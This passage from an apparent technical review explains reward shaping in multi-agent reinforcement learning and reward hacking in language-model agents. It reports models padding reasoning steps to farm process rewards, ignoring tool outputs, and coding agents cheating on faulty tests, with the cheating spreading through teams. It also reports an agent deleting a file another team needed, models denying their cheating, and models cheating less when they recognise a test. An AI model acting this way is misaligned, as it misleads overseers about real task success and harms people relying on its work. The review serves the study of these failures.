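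Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes the general problem in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A game with a shared reward is equivalent to a single-agent task if one controller chooses everyone's actions. When agents learn separately, this equivalence does not determine which of several good joint actions each agent will pick. Garrido-Merchán also notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another equilibrium gives a higher reward. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who chooses at random. In the assurance game, that action is joining when the solo reward is 3, but not when it is 6. Potential-based shaping does not change these comparisons, so it can only influence where the agents start.

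### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to revise the potential as they learn more about the task, or have an algorithm learn it along with the policy. Multiplying Φ by a weight that shrinks over time, to fade out the shaping, also makes it a changing potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the equilibria survive this if

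F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The telescoping sum works as before, provided that each potential enters both terms with the same value. Suppose the potential of a held plate falls from 3 to 1 while a chef is holding one. The correct rule charges the chef 2 points at that moment and 1 more when it puts the plate down. If the designers recompute the old term with the new function, the chef repays only 1 point and keeps 2.

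To test the theorem under bad conditions, Devlin and Kudenko drew the potential at random each time an agent entered a state. A single agent in a maze took longer to learn but still found the shortest route of 41 steps. In a version of Boutilier's game where the safe branch was worth 5 points, the unshaped agents matched less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials matched more often, even when the potentials favoured mismatching, and they never settled on a mismatch. The random rewards contained no useful advice in either case and probably helped by making the agents explore more. A gain from shaping therefore does not prove that the potential was well chosen.

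Designers can also combine potentials with difference rewards. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) propose two ways to do this in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. One keeps the guarantee about equilibria. The other adds potential-based shaping to a difference reward, and the potential supplies knowledge about which states are promising, which the difference reward alone does not. Devlin and colleagues report that this second method learned up to 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone or found joint policies up to 196% better.

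### Conditions that are easy to break

The proof requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. Otherwise the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains, and the agent is rewarded for the state it finishes in. With the 17-point kitchen potential and no discounting, a chef holding a finished but undelivered soup when time runs out would keep 17 points. The usual fix is to add a last step into an artificial end state with zero potential, which cancels the remaining term.

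The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, trained teams in a simulated factory and used γ = 1 in the shaping reward but mostly 0.95 in the learning algorithm. A little algebra shows what this does:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless. The rest is an ordinary dense reward, equal to 5% of the potential at every step when γ is 0.95. In the kitchen, a chef could pick up a plate, hold it for the whole game and gain a value of 3 points. The four-step loop would be worth about 1.6 points, which is no longer zero but is far less than the 16 points it earns under the ordinary plate reward at this discount factor.

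Ritz and colleagues judge the practical effect negligible, partly because of a fourth experiment in which they used γ = 1 throughout and added an end state with zero potential. That experiment is hard to interpret because its only reward is the change in a potential that rises by 1 for each completed task and falls with every step, collision or other violation. By the telescoping argument, if the potential starts and ends at zero, every policy has a total return of zero. If the paper describes the set-up completely, an exact learner would have had no basis for preferring one policy to another. The agents learned useful behaviour anyway, perhaps because they never fully learned about the final reward that cancels the earlier ones.

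That explanation is plausible because deep learning algorithms only approximate the values in the proofs. Ritz and colleagues point out that, even without shaping, no theorem guarantees that a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, finds the best policy. The theorem about potentials describes which policies are best under the reward but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find them. A potential with large swings could make the values harder for the network to estimate.

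### Finding a useful potential

A potential can meet all these conditions and still be useless. Setting Φ = 0 everywhere, for example, leaves the rewards unchanged. The ideal potential is the value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from each state if everyone plays well from there. Lu and colleagues show that an agent then only has to compare immediate rewards, because the potential already accounts for later ones. But finding the value function amounts to solving the task.

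In practice they use estimates. Klassen describes a grid in which each move succeeds 80% of the time, so the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the number of moves left, and the potential is the negative of that number. In a version with flags to collect in order, the estimate also depends on how many flags the agent has. The plate potential from the start of this section is a poor estimate because a plate has little value before any soup is cooking. Chefs still would not benefit from farming it, but untrained chefs would go to the plates first.

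Choosing a potential is harder for teams because the value of a state depends on what an agent's partners will do. A chef beside an empty pot is well placed if its partner is bringing onions, but not if the partner is idle. A potential for one agent therefore contains an assumption about the others, and it may steer the team towards the equilibrium in which that assumption is true.

Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, wrote such assumptions into the shaping reward by hand for KeepAway, a robot soccer task in which one team tries to keep the ball. They rewarded players for keeping their distance from teammates and for taking on particular roles. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the choice of potential as an open question and derive theirs from plans in STRIPS,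 a formal language that lists what each action requires and changes.

### Teams with a task for each agent

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) derives the potential from the task description. Agents move through rooms with numbered tokens, and a door opens only while some agent stands on the matching button. Each agent receives a task such as "reach token 6 and then 8" as a finite automaton, a diagram of stages that tracks the agent's progress. The team earns 1 point when all the tasks are complete. An agent's potential is 1 once its own task is complete and 0 before that.

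Without this shaping, every version of the method learned only poor solutions. When shaping was combined with a network pretrained to represent the tasks, two-agent teams completed all their tasks in 82% of episodes in one layout, and four-agent teams did so in 74% of episodes in a larger one. With shaping but no pretraining, the rates were 86% and 57%, so pretraining helped only the larger team. The agents also learned to hold doors open for each other, although the shaping did not directly reward this.

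The formula in the paper does not reset the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Unless the software does this, an agent that has completed its own task keeps a discounted point even if its teammates fail, and the claim that the best policies are unchanged does not strictly hold. Yalcinkaya and colleagues also compare shaping only with no shaping. An agent can complete its task only once per episode, so agents could not have farmed a plain 1-point bonus either, and the experiment does not show whether the potential-based form made a difference. The method also assumes that every agent sees the whole state and that the designers have specified which situations count as progress.

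### Preserving the order of outcomes

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) does not need a potential function. It learns a dense reward that replaces the sparse one and is meant to rank complete trajectories in the same order. The method alternates between training the agents on the current dense reward and training a neural network on pairs of recorded segments to give more reward to the segment that the sparse reward rates higher. Abboud and Gal prove that if the two rankings agree exactly for every agent, whatever the other agents do, the two rewards produce the same Nash equilibria.

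The proof assumes that both the environment and the partners' choices are deterministic. In the assurance game, the possible rewards are 0, 3 and 10. Replacing them with 0, 9 and 10 keeps the order, and both joining and both working alone are still equilibria. But joining is now worthwhile only if the partner joins more than 90% of the time, up from 30%. Potential-based shaping would keep that threshold at 30%. Learning agents usually choose somewhat at random, so a reward that preserves the order can still make the good equilibrium, where both join, much harder to reach.

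Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on groups of agents that had to find their way across a crowded grid to one goal after another. The environment paid 0.01 points for each step onto a waypoint of the planned route, and the researchers made this reward sparse by handing it over only every 20 steps. These are the results with the IPPO algorithm:

| | No shaping | Potential from distance | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
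| Reward in training, 16 agents | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| Reward in training, 32 agents | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| Collisions per step on new maps, 16 agents | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| Collisions per step on new maps, 32 agents | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

The agents behind the first two rows hardly reached any goals, although ARMS looks clearly better. Abboud and Gal counted arrivals and found that the 16 agents together averaged about half a goal per 256-step episode. The agents had learned to step back and forth, which put them on a waypoint about half the time. Training with much more exploration raised the count to about 8 goals per episode, or half a goal per agent. The collision figures come from agents trained this way. The paper gives no arrival counts for the other two methods, so it is unclear whether ARMS led to more arrivals.

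The oscillation is reward farming, and a perfect version of ARMS would not have removed it. Under the environment's own reward, agents gain by stepping onto a waypoint again, so a method that preserves the order of that reward also preserves the incentive to farm it. The same is true of potential-based shaping. Both guarantees apply to whatever reward the designers start from, so they are useful only if that reward matches the intended goal.

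### Paying once, or only when a step is useful

Many designers use simpler rules, such as rewarding each step only once. If the one-time rewards total at most B points, a policy that maximises the total reward can fall short of the best true return by at most B, because that is the most it could have gained from them. One-time rewards are in effect a potential that the agent never has to give back. The same idea works for quantities that grow back. In StarCraft, designers could reward damage only when it brings the enemy's remaining health and shields below their lowest level so far, so that removing a regrown shield would earn nothing.

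In Overcooked, a single payment per episode would be of little use, since the chefs have to make many soups. A payment can instead become available again after each delivery. Another rule, which Carroll and colleagues used for plates, is to pay only while the step is useful. The table compares these rules for one chef who repeats the four-step plate loop for 200 steps, in a kitchen where one pot of soup cooks once and nobody serves it:

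| When the chef earns 3 points for a plate | Points from the loop |
|---|---|
| At every pick-up | 150 |
| Only while a soup is cooking | 15 |
| Once per delivered soup | 3 |
| Potential-based, with repayment | 0 |

The simpler rules also have drawbacks. A chef must be able to observe whether the reward is still available, or identical situations will seem to earn different rewards. If the first chef to take a plate uses up the team's reward, the chefs may race for it, and if each chef has its own reward, both may fetch a plate when the soup needs only one. A usefulness condition also depends on the designers' foresight. The rule that rewards taking a plate only if none are lying on the counter prevents one loop but would not stop a chef in the constructed kitchen from putting plates back on the stack.

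Neither rule settles how to divide the rewards. When chef A cooked separately under the mixed reward, it was not farming, since every reward was for a step that a delivered soup needed. Rewarding steps only once per soup, or only when they are useful, would not change A's rewards, so A would still do better by not helping.

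## Step-by-step rewards for language-model agents and teams of them

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning can reward a model only for reaching the right answer, or also for the steps along the way. The designers of an Overcooked team face the same choice.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode is one complete response. The reward is typically sparse. In mathematics, for example, a program may give 1 point if the model's final answer matches the known one.

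A process reward is a reward for each step, such as one line of a calculation. People cannot mark every line that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to do it. This model learns from solutions whose steps people have marked as right or wrong, or from automatic estimates of how often a step leads to a correct answer. Yang and colleagues note that developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 for language models, because every response has a finite length. A late step then earns as much as an early one, so a model can keep adding easy steps for full reward until it reaches the length limit.

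### Why adding up the scores rewards padding

Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps. The process reward model gives three of them 0.9 and the fourth, which contains an error, 0.1. The model could also pad this solution with ten steps that are true but useless, such as restating the question, and earn 0.9 for each. The table compares both versions with a correct four-step solution:

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
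|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, four steps | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with ten padded steps | 11.8 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
| Correct, four steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution earns more than three times as much as the correct one. This is reward farming with a one-step loop. A 1-point bonus for the right answer would not prevent it, because the correct solution would then earn 4.6 points, while the wrong one would earn 5.5 with only three padded steps. Averaging the step rewards removes most of the incentive to pad, but padding still helps because it dilutes the bad step. Adding padded steps does not change the minimum step reward.

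*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on the minimum step score. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score as its return, and later steps receive zero. Developers already often use the minimum to choose among a model's answers to the same question, ranking each answer by the lowest score a process reward model gives any of its steps.

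Standard training software adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues adjust the scores first and leave the rest of the software alone:

adjusted score of step i = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + e^(−r₂/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

Here rᵢ is the original score of step i, n is the number of steps, and T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. At T = 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments, the adjusted scores of the wrong solution add up to 0.101 without padding and 0.103 with it. At T = 1 the totals would be 0.56 and 0.78, so setting T too high would bring back much of the reward for padding.

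Adding up the scores can also change which kinds of step the model learns to write. Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step response from training that has three steps of planning, followed by a solution with errors. Their process reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. The rewards from the first step on summed to 2.54, and those from the fifth step, where the first error occurs, summed to −1.07. Training on these sums would make the planning more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, until the model only planned. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps became less likely, especially the first wrong one.

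### What the minimum rule achieves

Cheng and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed process rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30, below where the model had started. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent correct:

| Reward in training | Five tests | AMC23 alone | Other four tests |
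|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Process rewards, minimum rule | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Both, with known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

(The paper's five scores for the third row average 48.3, not 49.3, so one of its figures is wrong.) The minimum rule made process rewards about as good as final-answer rewards, and the model reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The advantage of combining the two is less certain because, for this model, it comes almost entirely from AMC23. The combination also did best on average for the other two models, though, by 2 to 3 points.

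These scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't show what happened later. In every run with process rewards alone, the model eventually began to game them. In one run this began at step 270, when the process reward kept rising but the share of correct final answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rated these openings as harmless even though no solution followed. The minimum rule may also encourage such answers, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because an empty response never matches one.

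Another failure came from the baseline, the typical reward that a learning algorithm subtracts to measure whether a response did better than others. Subtracting it once per step penalised responses with many steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by computing the baseline per token.

Checking final answers has limits too. In a run that combined both kinds of reward and doubled the process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no points helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

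### Long, plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined how often a process reward would rank a wrong response first. They used VersaPRM, an existing collection of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, in which each line of reasoning is labeled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. They scored each response by adding up its labels, with a bonus for a correct final answer, and looked for the highest-scoring response to each question.

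Of all the responses, 7.4% were correct and had the top score for their question, while 3.2% were wrong and had the top score, so about three in ten top-scoring responses were wrong. Forbes and colleagues say the incentive is towards particularly long, plausible-seeming reasoning that does not lead to the right answer. Another 44.8% of responses were correct but scored below the top. That figure overstates the problem, because some of them were outscored only by another correct response.

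They tested two corrections that extend potential-based shaping. The simpler one subtracts the response's average process reward from each step's reward. In the example above, the four scores average 0.7, so the steps earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.6. These add up to zero, as they would for a response of any length, so only the reward for the final answer affects the total. The other correction leaves most scores unchanged. It lowers a wrong response's reward only if it would otherwise equal or exceed that of the best correct response, and raises a correct response's reward only if it would otherwise be lower than the best. With either correction, every correct response had the top score and no wrong response did.

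Forbes and colleagues only rescored recorded responses, so their results show which responses would score higher, not what a model would learn in training. This matters for the simpler correction because many learning algorithms credit a step only with the rewards from that step onwards. In the example, the rewards from the second step onwards add up to −0.2. Ten padded steps would raise the average that the correction subtracts to 0.84, and the rewards from the second step onwards would then add up to about −0.06. Under such an algorithm, padding would therefore still increase the reward credited to the second step, even though the total for the whole response is unchanged.

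### Rewards for calling tools

Language-model agents can also search the web, open pages and query databases. A program can easily check whether a tool call is well formed, but checking whether the agent used the result is harder. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies research agents, which answer questions by searching in several rounds. Their usual training reward combines a score for the final answer with a score for correct format, including the format of tool calls.

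An agent can earn both without reading what its tools return, for example by answering from memory. Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as behaviour that earns a high reward although the agent's reasoning and actions do not depend on the content of the tool responses. When they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens search results.

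A preference for one tool does not prove that the agent ignored the results, because search summaries may have been enough for many questions. In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of tool responses with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had found the information it needed. The paper gives one example and describes the pattern as consistent across questions, but does not report how often it occurred.

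Their remedy gives every retrieved passage an identification number. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relied on. Training then combines three rewards:

- **Citation reward.** Each step earns +1 if the statement is in the right form and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. The reward is the average over steps, so extra steps do not add to it.
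- **Sensitivity reward.** The software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the agent's probability of answering "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
- **Answer reward.** Early in training, this depends mainly on whether another language model finds that the cited passages support the answer. As the agent improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

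On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, the new agent scored 67.2, compared with 61.7 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. On a similar set, 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores were 78.0 and 67.4. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool to a set of biomedical questions, the new agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, and the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The new agent also spread its tool calls more evenly and switched tools when a response was empty.

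The new rewards leave a small loophole that gives an agent a reason to search even when it already knows the answer. An agent that answers immediately, without using a tool, gets no citation reward. If it instead makes a pointless search, calls the result unhelpful and cites nothing, it satisfies the citation rule and gets the full point, which adds a third of a point to the final reward. Because the citation reward is averaged over steps, repeating such searches doesn't increase it. The sensitivity reward tests only the agent's statement about whether the evidence was helpful, so an agent could learn to make that statement accurately and still not use the evidence in its answer.

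### Gamed checks that spread through a team

How rewards are divided also matters when several language models work together, as with the s³ agents that stopped sharing their numbers. Two studies from autumn 2026 examine a different problem, in which one agent finds a way to game a check and its teammates copy it. Both studies concern pass-or-fail tests rather than dense rewards. The agents write programs and cheat by passing the tests without solving the programming problem.

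In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, without training the models further. One test for each programming problem had the wrong expected result, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

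Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Nobody had asked them to cheat, but the team instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. That sentence accounts for the difference. When Vaid added it to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

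When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated. Vaid reports no comparison group with an empty record for that experiment, so it is unclear how many would have cheated anyway.

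Agents may treat a cheat in the record as permission to cheat, as Vaid argues, or they may learn from it how to cheat. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the fact that agents copied rejected cheats supports the second. A teammate's cheat was also the only working example an agent could find, because no honest program could pass. Seeing honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%.

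Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label, but 82% did when it marked the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

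Cheating also depends on the model. Four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Cheating that began in training

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, whereas in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) it came from reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues gave four small open models background documents about testing software, then trained them on hard programming problems, rewarding code that passed a test program with known weaknesses. The models learned to exploit those weaknesses. Hu and colleagues then put two of these models in teams with agents that had not received this training.

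The cheating spread to other models through example code, shared memory and written plans. After seeing ten submissions from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the smaller open models also cheated in almost none of theirs, possibly because they could not reproduce the trick. When the same trained model wrote plans for other models, every model that carried them out produced some cheating code, including some that had rarely copied the cheating from examples.

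Hu and colleagues also work out when cheating grows as agents build on each other's work. Let x be the share of cheats among the submissions that pass, and suppose it is small. The next agent looks at k of these submissions, so the chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that the agent copies a cheat when it sees one, and u the probability that it passes honestly when it sees none. Cheats then make up about kxθ of its attempts and honest passes about u, which gives

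new share of cheats ≈ (kθ/u) · x

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.63 for agents that pass honestly 80% of the time, so cheating dies out. On harder problems, where agents pass honestly only 30% of the time, the factor is 1.67 and cheating grows. In some chains of agents working on hard problems, cheating did persist or increase after its original source had left, and in one of these chains the comments justifying the cheat became more persuasive.

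Cheating also distorted how the team divided its work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four programmers based on the programmers' past test results. Several coordinators chose the cheating programmer more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, although the coordinators never cheated themselves.

Every programmer cheated less when asked to check its own code, and separate reviewers blocked most of the remaining cheats. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

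These studies don't show how agents gain by collecting a dense reward repeatedly, because a passed test is rewarded only once. But how often agents succeed honestly matters in both settings. Novice chefs in the constructed kitchen farm plates because they seldom deliver a soup, and cheating spreads among programmers who seldom pass the tests honestly. The studies also suggest that one agent's discovery can spread to a whole team if the agents see each other's work and scores. A shared record of process rewards might spread padding or empty tool calls in the same way, but neither study tested this.

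### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched that month. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

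According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's own figure for Gemini 4 Neon with those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

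| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Such rates depend on the tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that most would not admit it when asked. The two Claude models have the same rate in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark with more tempting shortcuts.

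A low rate may also reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single environment.

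In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 older models on tasks that they could complete honestly and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shared the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly to imitate examples and cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning and cheated in 13.9%. Models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Removing shortcuts, such as access to files containing the answers, cut cheating by 87.7% without reducing the number of tasks completed correctly.

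Thaman's agents worked alone, and as Vaid's experiments show, a low rate for a single agent can be a poor guide to a team.

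## Checking a dense reward before any agent is trained

Designers usually test a reward by training agents on it and adjusting its values until the agents do well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 surveyed practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Every change requires another training run, and each run reveals only the flaws that those agents learn to exploit. Designers can find some flaws before training by examining the reward and the rules of the task.

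### What experts produce by trial and error

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for one simple task. An agent is in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 time steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants, mostly doctoral students, had all studied or used reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, they chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

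The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy under the sparse reward did. Of the 30 rewards, 16 failed this check in at least one arrangement of food and water. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Testing only the easier adjacent-corner layouts would have missed 11 of the 16 flawed rewards.

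Most participants had rated how good each state was, without adding up what an agent could collect over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that does this is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 points per step indefinitely. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that gets there without becoming thirsty, eats ten times and walks back thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

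Even a reward that describes the task correctly may work with only one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on 107 of the rewards that participants had tried. One reward produced about 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, but only about one such step every 47 episodes with A2C. The gap remained large when they repeated the comparison 30 times. Across all 107 rewards, the rankings under different algorithms were mostly unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Changing only the discount factor, from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.8, had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings of 5,196 rewards.

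Booth and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but they suggest that large rewards may prevent an algorithm with a high learning rate from settling on a policy. The algorithms also explore differently, so a reward that helps one may not help another. A designer who adjusts the reward until one algorithm succeeds is partly compensating for that algorithm's weaknesses.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than their final choice. This is a lenient criterion for overfitting, since the participant may never have used that algorithm. The task also had only one agent. All the available algorithms could learn it from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway.

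### Searching for loops that earn reward

The thirsty agent's best policy was a loop, and designers can search for such loops before training. They draw the task as a graph in which each state is a point and each possible move is an arrow labelled with its shaping reward. They then remove the arrows that reach the goal, such as deliveries. If a remaining loop has a positive average reward, agents can keep collecting reward by repeating it. Designers can compare that average with the reward per step for completing the task to see whether repeating the loop is the better policy.

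The following graph describes one chef in the constructed kitchen, who can put a plate on the return shelf or straight back on the stack:

| From | Move | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: empty-handed at the stack | Take a plate | 2 | 3 |
| 2: holding a plate at the stack | Turn to the shelf | 3 | 0 |
| 2: holding a plate at the stack | Put the plate back on the stack | 5 | 0 |
| 3: holding a plate at the shelf | Put the plate down | 4 | 0 |
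| 4: empty-handed at the shelf | Turn to the stack | 1 | 0 |
| 5: empty-handed, not yet allowed a plate | Wait | 1 | 0 |

In 1978 Richard Karp published an algorithm that finds the loop with the lowest average weight in such a graph. *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) notes that reversing the signs of the weights makes it find the loop with the highest average instead. Reward designers don't appear to use the algorithm routinely, but it fits this problem well.

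With n states, the algorithm calculates D_k(v), the most reward that a route of exactly k moves from a chosen starting state can collect if it ends in state v, for every k from 0 to n. Starting from state 1, the values are:

| Moves | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | – | – | 3 | – |
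| 4 | 3 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | 6 | 6 | – | 6 |

The highest average reward of any loop is then

max over v of [ min over k < n of (D_n(v) − D_k(v)) / (n − k) ]

where the calculation skips the dashes. State 2 gives (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75 for k = 1 and (6 − 6)/1 = 0 for k = 4, so its minimum is 0. States 3 and 5 each give (6 − 3)/3 = 1. The highest average is therefore 1 point per step. The best five-move route to state 5 is 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 5, which contains the loop responsible: take a plate, put it back and wait. A skilled team in this kitchen earns about 0.83 points per chef per step by cooking, so the reward needs fixing.

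The same search can test whether a shaping reward is potential-based. If it is, and there is no discounting, the shaping reward around every loop adds up to zero, so the highest and lowest averages must both be zero. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the reverse is also true: when both averages are zero, the shaping reward is potential-based.

Karp's algorithm becomes impractical in realistic tasks because its running time grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of arrows. A kitchen with six floor squares, one pot and five free counters has about 189 million states, counting the chefs' positions, the directions they face, what they hold, the stage of the soup and the objects on the counters. Each state has 36 joint actions, so there are nearly 7 billion arrows. The search would need more than 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about 40 years at a billion per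 second.

Faster methods exist, but *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) calls the problem basically equivalent to exactly solving a task that has no randomness. Designers who could solve the task exactly would have little need for a learning algorithm. One alternative, Howard's policy iteration, improves a policy in rounds until no change helps. It always finds a best policy, but *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the task.

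Designers can instead record episodes from agents that act at random, follow scripts or have had some training. Whenever a state recurs without a delivery in between, they calculate the average shaping reward per step since the first visit. A chef at the stack who picks among six actions at random completes the three-step plate loop about once in 216 attempts, so even a short recording is likely to contain it. But finding the shield loop in StarCraft requires recordings of skilled agents.

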